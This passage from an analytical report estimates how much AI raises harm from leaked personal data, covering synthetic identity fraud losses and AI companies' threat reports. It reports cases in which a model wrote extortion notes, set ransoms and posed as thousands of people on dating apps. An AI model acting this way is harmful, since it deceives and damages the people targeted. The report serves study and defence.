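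Ethical guidance on using leaked data is thin. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* reviewed more than 20 papers and found that they dealt with the ethics inconsistently and sometimes not at all. *Ethical conundrums* (2025), about data hacked from far-right platforms, found little to guide researchers or the committees that review their work. In Data & Society's *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data*, two co-authors disagreed about using roughly 15 gigabytes of data leaked from the membership site Patreon. One thought they could use it like a newspaper archive, while the other thought that doing so would fail several ethical tests.

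*Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data* (Boustead and Herr) advises researchers to consider how the data became public. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (Ienca and Vayena, 2021) treats research using hacked data as problematic unless an exception applies. Whether one applies depends on how the researchers process the data and how much the study benefits society.

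An uplift trial that used stolen files would be hard to justify. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of leaked records from the ransomware group Conti, justified its work partly by not trying to identify anyone. The purpose of the trial proposed here is to identify people. It would create profiles that no thief had yet assembled, and might send victims' records to an AI company's servers. The benefit to society could be large, but researchers can get most of it from a stand-in corpus, so they can't claim the stolen files are necessary and should not use them.

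### Signs of a failed trial

Earlier trials suggest several warning signs that should make readers doubt a result, whichever way it points:

- Nearly everyone fails, or nearly everyone succeeds, in every arm. The task was then too hard or too easy to show what the model adds.
- People in the old-tools arms use AI. If a fifth of them do, and perform as well as the official AI users, the model's effect with the corpus falls from 80 profiles to 64, and the ratio falls from ninefold to about 3.5. Only 4 of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet group admitted to any use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.
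- People avoid working without AI. In a trial of software developers described by METR (2026), 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR considers the resulting estimate unreliable and probably too low. Assigning fixed tasks prevents this, but people may still drop out.
- The model changes partway through. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that what seemed to be the same model had begun to refuse more requests. A trial should use a fixed version and record it.
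- Participants find the answers ready-made. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found test questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for one of their tests early.
- The scorers know who used AI, or accept polished reports without checking. Yu and colleagues found that reports written by models could be inaccurate or incomplete, and checked each claim against a record of what the participant had done.

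A sound trial can also mislead if people apply its result to work it didn't include. The fourfold gain in accuracy among Zhang and colleagues' novices came on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Hong and colleagues, using models from the same period, found no significant gain in completing laboratory work. Building profiles is computer work, so a leaked-data trial may well find a large effect, but it would not measure whether a thief could turn the profiles into money.

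## From linked records to losses: synthetic identity fraud

A finished profile causes no financial loss until a lender, shop or government office accepts it. To estimate losses from a trial's result, a tester has to know how many profiles are accepted and how much each one then costs. Synthetic identity fraud is a useful example because it depends more than most crimes on identity data that never goes out of date. Most of the evidence comes from the United States. PaymentsJournal, summarising a Federal Reserve report, links the fraud's prevalence there to the country's reliance on fixed identifiers such as Social Security numbers.

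### Borrowers who don't exist

Synthetic identity fraud is fraud under an invented identity that combines real personal details with made-up ones. The real detail is often a Social Security number, while the name or birth date attached to it may be false. In ordinary identity theft, the thief impersonates a real person. If a thief borrowed money in the name of the clinic's accountant, the accountant would probably find out when a debt collector wrote to her.

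A person whose number is used in a synthetic identity may not find out for years. According to *Watching Out for Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2017), from the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), criminals often use the numbers of children, the elderly and the homeless because these people are not actively using credit. So a lender has no earlier credit history to compare with the application, and the number's owner has little reason to check their credit file. A girl whose number leaks when she is six may discover the false records only when she applies for her first credit card at 18.

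An invented borrower looks like a real customer to the lender. GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024) explains that the account can seem healthy for years before the payments stop. The lender then can't find the borrower, as also happens when real people default and move away. Since no victim complains, the lender often writes the loss off as bad debt instead of recording it as fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud* encourages lenders to review their credit losses and separate this fraud from ordinary defaults.

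This delay limits what we can learn about AI from loss figures. In *Auto Fraud Losses Higher Among Those in Traditionally Better Risk Tiers*, the credit bureau TransUnion looked at loans made between March and September 2023 and counted the fraud losses two years later. On that schedule, losses from fraud in loans made in late 2026 will be counted in late 2028.

Some bad debts also disappear from credit files through what TransUnion calls credit washing, in which a borrower falsely claims that a debt resulted from identity theft and the credit bureau removes it. According to TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud*, lenders made early write-offs on 12.5 per cent of accounts opened after such a removal, compared with 3.7 per cent of similar accounts. False claims may therefore inflate the count of identity thefts while real synthetic fraud stays hidden among the bad debts.

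### What the loss figures count

Published figures for synthetic identity fraud run from $182 million to $40 billion a year. The highest is the top of a range of industry estimates in the Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender*. The table compares other common figures, including two for identity theft in general. Its sources include the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019), TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) and GAO. The numbers from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, come from Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*, and those from the research firm Datos Insights come from Mitek's *The business impact of synthetic identity fraud*.

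| Source | Figure | What it counts | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, in Experian | 1.36 million reports, 2025 | Identity theft of all kinds, without a dollar total | Reports |
| FBI | $185.8 million, 2025 | Losses in 31,675 identity-theft complaints | Reported losses |
| U.S. Treasury, in GAO | $182 million, 2021 | Suspected synthetic fraud in about 3,000 reports by financial institutions | Reported suspicions |
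| Federal Reserve | $6 billion, 2016 | Lenders' losses to synthetic identities | Estimate |
| Study cited by the Boston Fed, in GAO | $20 billion, 2020 | Losses from synthetic identity fraud | Estimate |
| Datos Insights, in Mitek | $2.94 billion, 2025 | Losses on unsecured credit | Estimate |
| Datos Insights, in Mitek | $3.12 billion, 2026 | Losses on unsecured credit | Forecast |
| TransUnion | $2.6 billion, end of 2025 | Credit available to synthetic identities on four types of loan | Exposure |

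The FBI and FTC figures depend on someone noticing a theft and reporting it, so they miss most synthetic fraud. The FTC's figure of $15.9 billion in losses comes from fraud reports, and half of it is investment scams, though people often confuse it with the agency's identity-theft count. It also understates total fraud because many victims never report their losses, as an FTC official pointed out in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

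Financial institutions are better placed to spot an invented borrower, but they seem to report very few. Digital Transactions' *How IDs Invented out of Whole Cloth Have Become a Fast-Growing Scourge* cites the Federal Reserve's paper for an average write-off of $15,000 per case. At that average, $6 billion would mean about 400,000 cases in 2016, compared with 3,000 reports in 2021. The years differ and one report can cover several accounts, but the gap still supports GAO's view that the $182 million is probably an underestimate because lenders book many cases as credit losses.

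TransUnion's exposure figure is the amount that synthetic identities could borrow on car loans, bank and shop credit cards, and unsecured personal loans. It is neither a loss nor a yearly total. Still, the $20 billion loss estimate for 2020 is ten times the exposure TransUnion found at the end of 2021. Other kinds of lending could explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from different ways of deciding which borrowers are invented. Datos Insights' estimate for unsecured credit alone is also higher than TransUnion's exposure for all four types of loan. The Federal Reserve warned in 2019 that inconsistent definitions and detection methods made this fraud hard to measure, and the newer figures have the same problem.

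Forecasts need even more caution. Mitek, which sells identity checks, describes the rise in Datos Insights' figures from $1.80 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025 as roughly 16 per cent a year, but it is about 10 per cent.

None of this evidence shows a large effect from AI so far. Only 460 of the FBI's identity-theft complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $1.6 million, but few victims would know whether a thief had used AI to fill in a form. A Federal Reserve article repeats an outside report's claim that synthetic identity fraud grew eight-fold worldwide in 2025. But TransUnion's figure for American lenders' exposure fell from $3.1 billion to $2.6 billion that year, and to $2.4 billion by June 2026. TransUnion suggests that criminals may be moving to less prepared sectors, such as education and healthcare, which is plausible, but it gives no count of synthetic identities in those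 sectors. Its lending figures also cover only the identities it can recognise as synthetic, so they could miss the best-made ones.

### Whether breaches cause identity theft

We can't tell from loss figures how much fraud began with a leak. One way to find out is to follow up individual breaches, as GAO did in *Data Breaches Are Frequent, but Evidence of Resulting Identity Theft Is Limited* (2007). Of the 24 largest breaches reported between January 2000 and June 2005, it found evidence of fraud on existing accounts after three and of new accounts after one. These low counts could mean either that most of the stolen data went unused or that criminals used it in ways investigators couldn't trace.

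*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that American state laws requiring organisations to tell people about breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. States adopted these laws in different years, so the study used FTC reports from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in identity theft in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one.

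The laws could have worked by prompting victims to protect themselves or by pushing companies to guard data better. Either explanation implies that breaches were causing some identity theft. The 6.1 per cent figure measures only the effect of the laws, and breaches could cause a much larger share of identity theft. A warning may make people more likely to report a theft, which would hide part of the laws' benefit. Because the data came from victims' reports, the study provides little evidence about synthetic identities.

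Later work has not settled how large the effect is. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, studied American breaches and identity thefts from 2005 to 2017. States with more breaches also had more identity theft, but this was because bigger states had more of both. Disclosure laws seemed to reduce identity theft slightly.

In *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (2018), Mikhed and Vogan used credit files to study people exposed by a 2012 breach at South Carolina's tax department. Some of them froze their credit files or started monitoring them, but they kept using their existing cards and didn't change lenders. This is good evidence of how people respond to a breach, but it doesn't measure how much fraud followed. Credit freezes also make that fraud harder to study, because they may prevent some of the thefts that researchers want to count.

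Tracing a loss to one leak is difficult even with a suspect in custody. TransUnion found full Social Security numbers in 78 per cent of American breaches in 2025, so many numbers have probably leaked several times. Suppose a girl's number is in five leaks and a thief takes it from one of them. Without that leak, he could have found the number in any of the other four, so each leak on its own seems to have caused almost no harm, although the crime would have been impossible if none of the five had happened. A synthetic identity makes tracing even harder, because its real details may come from different leaks.

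Organisations could get better evidence by planting invented customers in their own databases. If someone later applies for credit with one of those customers' details, the data almost certainly came from that database or a copy of it. This method would still miss criminals who used only the real records.

### From a test result to dollars

Without a reliable figure for the harm from past leaks, a tester has to build an estimate in steps:

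*losses = records × share linkable × share used × share passing checks × loss per success*

Here, "records" means distinct people. A person is linkable if a thief can correctly assemble the details he needs about them. The "share used" is the proportion of linkable people whose details end up in an application. It depends on whether the expected gain covers the cost. The table works through an invented leak. All its figures are illustrative except the $15,000, which is the Federal Reserve's average for 2016. The last column starts from the losses without AI and changes one factor at a time to its value with AI.

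| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Losses if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $1.2 million |
| Share linkable | 40% | 50% | $1.5 million |
| Share used | 0.5% | 5% | $12 million |
| Share passing checks | 4% | 6% | $1.8 million |
| Loss per success | $15,000 | $15,000 | $1.2 million |
| **Total losses** | **$1.2 million** | **$22.5 million** | |

Without AI, thieves make 2,000 applications and 80 succeed. With AI, they make 25,000 and 1,500 succeed, so losses are almost 19 times as high if the average loss per successful application stays the same. Most of that increase comes from thieves using a larger share of the leaked records, which multiplies the number of applications by 12.5, while the success rate rises from 4% to 6%.

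A simpler chain would leave out the share of linkable records that thieves use and assume they try them all. Losses would then be $240 million without AI and $450 million with it. AI would appear to less than double the harm, because the figure without AI would include all the applications that thieves didn't find worthwhile before AI.

Of the tests described earlier, a linkage test gives the share linkable, and a four-arm trial gives the change in profiles per dollar. That change is a starting point for the share used, but the tester has to remove any improvement in linking first, or she will count it twice. Neither test measures the last two factors, so she needs data from lenders and credit bureaus for those.

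Doubling any one factor doubles the losses, so the factors that can rise most matter most. If thieves can already link 40 per cent of people, perfect linking would multiply losses by only 2.5. A passing share of 4 per cent could rise at most 25-fold, and a share used of 0.5 per cent at most 200-fold. A tester with limited time should therefore spend less of it on improving her estimate of linkage accuracy and more on finding out how many applications thieves would make.

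The loss per successful application, like the number of records, changes the dollar total but not the multiple. Cobalt Intelligence's *TransUnion Says Credit Washers Erased $10 Billion* reports average fraud losses of $19,611 on a car loan, $3,427 on an unsecured personal loan and $940 on a credit card. These averages cover all fraud, not only synthetic identities. The 1,500 successful applications would cause losses of $1.4 million if all were for credit cards and $29.4 million if all were for car loans. Lenders may check larger loans more carefully, so a tester shouldn't combine the highest loss with the highest passing share.

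If AI had already raised losses 19-fold across the United States, exposure to synthetic identities should have risen sharply too. TransUnion's measure of this exposure was only about a fifth higher in June 2026 than at the end of 2021. The invented numbers in the AI column are therefore probably too high for lending so far, unless better checks have offset much of the increase or TransUnion is missing many of the new identities.

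The chain also counts only lenders' losses. Each of the 1,500 successful applications may use a real person's Social Security number, and GAO's Cruz Cain (2026), in *GSA Needs to Address Fraud Threats and Technical Issues*, told Congress that people whose numbers are used this way may later have trouble getting credit or benefits. An estimate should report the number of people affected as well as the dollar total.

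### Checks against government records

The share of applications that pass depends partly on the thief's skill, but lenders can also change it. Since 2020, the Social Security Administration has let banks and their service providers check electronically whether an applicant's name, Social Security number and birth date match its records. The check requires the applicant's consent and returns only a yes or no. If the number belongs to a child and the name to an invented adult, the result should be no. Using a language model to make the application more convincing wouldn't change that result, because the check only compares those three details with the records.

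Suppose lenders used this check on every applicant and the passing share in the worked example fell to 0.2 per cent. Only 50 of the 25,000 applications made with AI would succeed. Losses would be $750,000, less than the $1.2 million that thieves took without AI when checks were weaker.

Lenders don't use the service very widely. GAO interviewed 16 companies, including some that had not signed up. Ten said the yes-or-no answer limited the service's usefulness, since a no can mean fraud, a typing error or a name that doesn't match the official record. Eight said the fees were relatively high, and several had cut back, mostly by limiting the check to riskier customers and products. The Social Security Administration has resisted giving more detailed answers, partly because fraudsters could learn from them.

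A yes confirms that the details belong together but not that they belong to the applicant. A thief with the joined AT&T file from 2025 already has matching sets of all three. Wider checking might therefore push some criminals from synthetic identities to ordinary identity theft. Victims would then notice more of the crimes, so reports to the FTC could rise even if total losses fell.

A credit freeze helps against ordinary identity theft. According to Experian, it restricts access to a person's credit report, which effectively blocks new credit applications until she lifts it. A freeze is probably less reliable against a synthetic identity, because the bureau has to recognise that an application with a different name and birth date involves the person who froze her file.

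According to Biometric Update's *New report warns federal fraud controls are falling behind*, federal investigators estimated that three large pandemic relief programmes made about $79 billion in fraudulent payments tied to stolen or invalid Social Security numbers. According to the report it describes, better analysis could have caught these losses before the money went out. Some of the numbers were invalid rather than stolen, so leaks can't account for the whole sum. But most of the payments came before ChatGPT existed, so criminals didn't need a language model to exploit identity data on a huge scale when the checks were poor.

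### AI-made documents and faces

Many institutions also ask for a photograph of an identity document, sometimes with a selfie. Cruz Cain's testimony describes how Login.gov, the U.S. government's sign-in service, looks for tampering in the image of a driving licence, compares its details with official licence data and checks that the phone number belongs to the applicant. AI mainly helps a fraudster get past the image checks, while leaked data helps with the comparison against official records because the details on a stolen licence scan are genuine. A fraudster with both may therefore pass checks that would stop someone with only one, and a four-arm trial can measure this kind of interaction effect.

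Some evidence suggests that this is already happening, but it is thin. In May 2025, the agency that runs Login.gov disclosed that suspected fraudulent accounts had passed its identity checks. Its anti-fraud team found signs of fraud in all the accounts it investigated and expected the attempts to become far more sophisticated. Cruz Cain doesn't attribute these accounts to AI or say how many there were. In a 2024 alert, the U.S. Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network said that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly fake identity documents. Neither source gives the share of AI-made fakes that pass identity checks.

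Falling fraud rates are hard to interpret as well. TransUnion's clients flagged 3.4 per cent of American online transactions as suspected fraud in 2025, down from 4.6 per cent a year earlier. TransUnion suggests that synthetic identities and deepfakes may be hiding fraud that will be detected months later. The fall could also mean that there was less fraud, or that clients had changed what they flag.

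A company that verifies identities could directly measure how much AI changes the share of forgeries that pass, which is only a guess in the worked example. With volunteers' permission, it could run genuine documents, conventional forgeries and AI-made forgeries through its own system and compare the pass rates of the two kinds of forgery. It should also report how many genuine documents the system rejects, because a lender can always stop more fakes by turning away more real customers.

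## Checking the estimate against observed misuse

Most of the shares in a loss estimate come from laboratory tests or educated guesses. Real cases can show whether anyone does what the estimate assumes, such as using a model to join old leaks and choose victims. Nearly all the public cases come from AI companies, which look for misuse of their own models, ban the accounts responsible and describe some of the cases in reports.

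### Old leaks joined to new ones

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the case closest to the clinic example. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Anthropic's model, Claude, to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including party donor and member records. One campaign platform yielded about 140,000 records that included users' political opinions.

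The activist then built a search service and loaded it with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from justice system breaches. The software standardized identity and phone numbers, compared the breaches with one another and joined them to the newly stolen files. The activist published the result on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Anthropic stresses that one person built the entire platform.

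This is good evidence that old leaks can become more harmful when someone joins them to new ones, but much weaker evidence of how much AI added to the harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many people the service exposed, how many searches visitors made, what happened to anyone they found or how long the service took to build. A skilled programmer could have built a similar service in 2021, given enough time.

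The case also shows a use of AI that most linking and reading tests leave out. In those tests, a model usually compares the records or reads the messages itself, so the cost rises with each record. The activist had Claude help write a program, and ordinary software could then search the rows at almost no extra cost. In the threshold rule, this mainly reduces the set-up cost *F*, not the cost per record *c*. Suppose a thief expects a $5,000 profit from a set of files before paying for software. She won't pay a programmer $20,000 to build it, but she will pay $500 in model fees. A trial should therefore let participants use the model to write software and record that cost separately.

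A second case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them ran a shop for stolen payment cards that showed buyers the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. The same system made several French breach datasets searchable, including about 400,000 telecom records with bank account identifiers. Anthropic says this person used Claude to develop the shop, but doesn't say whether Claude helped combine the datasets. The case therefore shows that a criminal thought old leaks were worth organising, but it doesn't establish that AI made this worthwhile.

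### Choosing victims and setting demands

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone on a Russian-language hacking forum who used Claude to analyse infostealer logs. Claude categorised the websites victims had visited, ranked the victims' interests by how often they visited each site and profiled their behaviour. This is the ranking stage of the threat model, applied to data that is usually too large to read by hand.

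The evidence is a demonstration, which the person posted on the forum. Anthropic does not give the number of logs or identify anyone a criminal attacked because of a profile. Ordinary software can also count visits to websites, so a fair test would have to separate that counting from what the model added.

In the report's main case, a criminal used Claude Code, which lets the model write and run programs, in an extortion campaign. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude extracted personal, financial and medical records from the stolen files, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote ransom notes tailored to each organisation. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, although the report's summary says some exceeded $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone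 paid.

These files were newly stolen, so the case doesn't show that AI has made old ones profitable. But the model also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", with several ways to make money from each victim. One was to extort individuals whose records were in the files, as the clinic's thief wants to do. Anthropic doesn't say that any of these individuals received a demand. The sample plans and ransom notes in the report are simulations, so their wording isn't evidence of what the criminal wrote.

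The same report's entry on a synthetic identity service is of little use for checking the loss estimate, because its descriptions of the criminal, the techniques and the impact repeat word for word those in the entry on a shop for stolen cards. The only information specific to the service is that someone launched it and used Claude for parts of its infrastructure.

The fraud chapter of the 2026 report covers a single case, which didn't involve leaked data. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps, on which Claude posed as thousands of people. Over two weeks it sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, an average of at most about 94 each. The threat model's allowance of $20 to approach each victim now looks too high for a criminal who can automate the conversation. But people on a dating app want to talk, while a patient who receives a threat may not reply, and the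 studio still paid real people to make video calls.

### Governments and large sets of personal data

Finding out who owns a phone number is the first step in the clinic example, and a government-backed Iranian group has tried to automate it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the group, APT42, tried to use Google's Gemini to build a tool that would turn plain-language questions into searches of sensitive personal data. The tool was meant to find a phone number's owner, track a person's travel and list people who had something in common. Google disabled the accounts. The group gave Gemini the layout of its databases, but Google doesn't say where the data came from or whether any of it had leaked.

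Most of the cases in the surveillance chapter of Anthropic's 2026 report use public posts or government records, but they are still useful evidence about labour. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that went from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. This is the nearest thing in the report to a comparison of work with and without AI, but we would need the unit's earlier staffing and output to calculate how much more each analyst now produces.

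Large numbers in these cases can also be misleading. One Iranian organisation claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 people in a year. Claude helped it build an interface for what was probably a government case-management system and analysed about 155,000 tweets, from which the organisation picked out 39 opposition accounts. Attributing all 6,388 profiles to Claude would greatly exaggerate its role. Like the stalker in the threat model, another Iran-linked operator already knew whom to target. It started with a list and used Claude to gather public information about hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.

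OpenAI's reports contain less about personal records. IT Brew (2025) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for help with large-scale monitoring, including analysing social media datasets, but had not carried out any monitoring. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that used ChatGPT to extract usernames and format data for spreadsheets. Cleaning a leaked file involves much the same work and looks just as harmless.

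The table compares the cases with the six stages of the threat model.

| Stage | Observed use of AI | Data involved |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain | The activist and the extortionist broke into organisations | Newly stolen |
| Parse | The activist's software standardised identity and phone numbers | Old leaks and newly stolen files |
| Link | The same software joined the breaches | Old leaks and newly stolen files |
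| Rank | A forum member profiled the owners of infostealer logs | Stolen logs of unstated age |
| Approach | Claude posed as people on dating apps | No leaked data |
| Cash out | People still make most of the decisions | Mostly newly stolen |

None of these cases follows old records through all six stages to a measured loss. They make it more plausible that AI helps with the middle stages. Anthropic also observed that people are still heavily involved in making money from the results, which is consistent with cashing out being a bottleneck. But the cases don't provide any of the percentages needed to estimate the loss.

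### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and judges it by "speed, scale, and depth". It doesn't define those three terms precisely or score the cases on them. It gives some figures, such as the roughly three hours one break-in took to go from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems, but these describe only what happened with AI. Anthropic relies on judgement to estimate what would have happened without it, for example that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators are well placed to make that judgement, but it can't provide a ratio of harm with AI to harm without it.

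For leaked data, speed could be defined as the time from receiving the files to producing the first usable profile, scale as the number of distinct people profiled, and depth as the number of correct details per person from a fixed list. The activist's case has no figure for speed, a count of rows instead of people for scale, and only a description of the kinds of data for depth.

If companies recorded these figures, researchers could compare them with the results of a controlled trial. Suppose a banned account had profiled 600 people in a week, while skilled trial participants with old tools and similar files averaged 20. The ratio would be 30, but partly because companies publish their most striking cases. Comparing that account with the best participant, who might have profiled 50, would give a more cautious ratio of 12.

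The cases fit the view that AI makes existing crimes cheaper. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), criminals were adding AI to the way they already worked, and one scam network wanted it to make its work more efficient and error-free. Anthropic argues that AI lowers an attacker's costs while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged, so previously marginal targets become worth attacking. This is the same reasoning as the threshold rule, but Anthropic doesn't support it with measurements of any attacker's costs before and after using AI.

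### A risk score for 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a larger study that doesn't rely on a few memorable cases. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The study scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second.

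Because the score adds its components instead of multiplying them, a case can score high even with no known victim. Suppose each component has a maximum of 10 points, though Anthropic's own weights may differ. Someone with clear criminal intent who gets a lot of help from the model, but has no known victim, might score 8, 8 and 0. Someone with moderate scores for intent, help and harm might get 5, 5 and 5. The first person ranks higher if the components are added (16 to 15), but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied (125 to 0).

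Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to notice dangerous users before anyone got hurt. Addition is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but they also say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. A rise in the score therefore doesn't show that losses have risen, and an account with a score of 80 hasn't necessarily done twice as much harm as one with 40.

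The rise from 33 to 56 per cent could also come partly from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that in each half of the year there are 800 low-risk offenders and 200 at medium risk or above. In the first half, the company catches 80 of the low-risk group and 40 of the others, so 33 per cent of the accounts it studies are at medium risk or above. In the second half, it again catches 80 of the low-risk group but 102 of the others, which raises the share to 56 per cent even though the mix of offenders hasn't changed.

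Detection of the riskier group would have had to improve about 2.5-fold to explain the whole rise in this example, which is a lot for six months. Guru and colleagues also found that requests for help finding accounts inside a network and automatically extracting data became more common, while requests for help with malware development and phishing became less common. This supports a real change in behaviour, but it comes from the same subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because there was enough detail to classify their methods.

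The strongest sign of a high-risk account was the use of AI for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The 54 people who did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Someone working on files stolen years ago has no network to move through, so the clinic's thief might not score highly even if she were very successful.

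### Where the catalogue of techniques stops

Guru and colleagues classified the accounts using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups the techniques under 14 tactics, from researching a target to damaging it. Security teams use it to describe attacks in the same terms, so a technique with no entry is likely to be missing from their statistics.

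ATT&CK includes techniques for collecting data from a computer, packaging it and sending it out. It also covers gathering information about a victim's identity, which comes before a break-in, and financial theft, which comes near the end. Parts of the thief's work could fit under those headings, but ATT&CK has no obvious place for the steps in between, when she joins stolen datasets, reads them for secrets and chooses the people worth approaching.

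Guru and colleagues identify a different gap and want ATT&CK to cover AI agents that link many techniques together and make decisions without a person. All 13,873 of their observations fitted an existing category, but this doesn't show that ATT&CK covers everything else, because they looked for behaviour it describes and selected accounts they could map onto it. A person who only sorted stolen records could easily have been left out of the study.

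A modest improvement would be to add labels for parsing, linking, reading and ranking stolen data, either in ATT&CK or a separate list. Companies could then count how often they see each activity and record whether it involves new or old data. The labels would need a rule about evidence of criminal intent, because most people who match customer records do so as part of their jobs.

### What AI companies can and can't see

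Even with better labels, a company sees only part of the misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. One company might receive a request to clean a spreadsheet, while another receives a request for help writing persuasive messages. Neither request looks very alarming on its own. The activist ran the campaign on stolen access keys, which mixed the criminal traffic with the legitimate owners' traffic. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes services that give offenders anonymous access to models and switch between accounts automatically.

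Companies can't monitor an open model that runs on someone else's computer. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a national surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system writes its intelligence files with a model that runs on site, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. Google also suspects an alleged China-linked group of using open models, according to SiliconANGLE. This gap in monitoring is especially large for leaked data because, as the linkage tests showed, a small open model can be good enough to link records.

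Some companies have sources of evidence beyond their own models. Google's investigators work on break-ins at other organisations, and in May 2026 they described an attack program that they were confident someone had developed with AI, although probably not Gemini. They based this partly on the long explanatory comments and invented severity score in the code. A list of matched names and addresses contains no such traces. If the thief uses a model to find the accountant and then writes the threat herself, the accountant can't tell that AI was involved.

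Police figures have the same weakness, since the FBI's count of complaints that mention AI depends on what victims notice. Investigators would get better data by recording the AI tools they find on suspects' seized computers. The sample would be small and unusual because it would include only people who got caught, but it would cover open models as well as commercial ones.

The selection of cases causes the opposite problem. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has eight case studies, three about scams and four about covert influence operations, but these counts don't show how common each type of misuse is overall. The companies also have reasons to publish their investigators' successes, and they may leave out other cases to protect victims or avoid teaching offenders.

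Published cases understate the total amount of misuse because many cases are missing, and they overstate how serious the average case is because striking ones are more likely to be published. We can't correct for both by multiplying the published cases by a factor, because nobody knows how many are missing or how those differ from the published ones. The published cases can establish that a kind of misuse happens and give a minimum count. To estimate how common it is, a company could draw a random sample of the accounts it bans and publish the share that were used to work on leaked records, along with the number it couldn't classify.

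### The argument that AI isn't behind the breaches

Hunt (2026), who runs Have I Been Pwned and so sees many of the large breaches that become public, thinks that claims about AI are exaggerated. In October, he wrote in *Weekly Update 525* that he had not seen a single recent breach orchestrated by AI, but had seen many examples of young people tricking employees over the telephone.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report from the month before, which describes a break-in at a software provider and the theft of data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Hunt and Anthropic may disagree partly because they can observe different things. Hunt sees the data and often learns how the thief got in, while Anthropic sees what the thief typed into Claude. Anthropic also says that most of this group's break-ins began with stolen credentials, and that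 its members tricked employees by phone. A thief could therefore gain access through a phone call and then use an AI agent to exploit it.

Even if Hunt is entirely right, his point is about how thieves obtain new records, which is the first stage of the threat model. The clinic's thief already has her three files, and she could use AI to join them even if it never helped anyone steal another record. The billions of records already in circulation would also still be there. A patient can use Have I Been Pwned to learn that her email address is in a leak, but not whether anyone has read the leaked data.

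Hunt's experience does matter for forecasts of how much the stock of leaked data will grow. If most large breaches still come from tricking people over the phone, a forecast shouldn't assume that better models have already increased the supply of stolen data. A tester could still find that AI has made the existing data more dangerous.

### Decoy records

The invented customers that could help trace fraud to a particular database can also show how criminals use leaked data, whatever tools they have. Researchers would give these invented customers monitored email addresses and phone numbers, let the decoys' records leak and wait for someone to use them.

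Earlier experiments showed that this works for records that are ready to use. In *How fast will identity thieves use stolen info?* (2017), the Federal Trade Commission described posting details of 100 invented consumers on a website where criminals share stolen data. The first attempt to use the details came within nine minutes of the second posting, and there were more than 1,200 attempts in total. In *What Happens After You Are Pwnd* (2016), Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini leaked the passwords to 100 Gmail accounts and watched the accounts for seven months. Some intruders only looked around, but others searched the messages for valuable information, sent spam or locked the owner out.

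Both experiments took place before ChatGPT and used working logins or payment details, so we can learn little from them about records that take work to exploit. A new experiment could include three kinds of decoy: a single record with everything a criminal needs, a set of details split between two files, and a valuable fact that appears only in a long email archive. The table shows invented results for 1,000 decoys of each kind.

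| Kind of decoy | Approached in year 1 | Approached in year 3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to use | 200 | 240 | 1.2-fold |
| Split between two files | 10 | 60 | 6-fold |
| Buried in an email archive | 2 | 20 | 10-fold |

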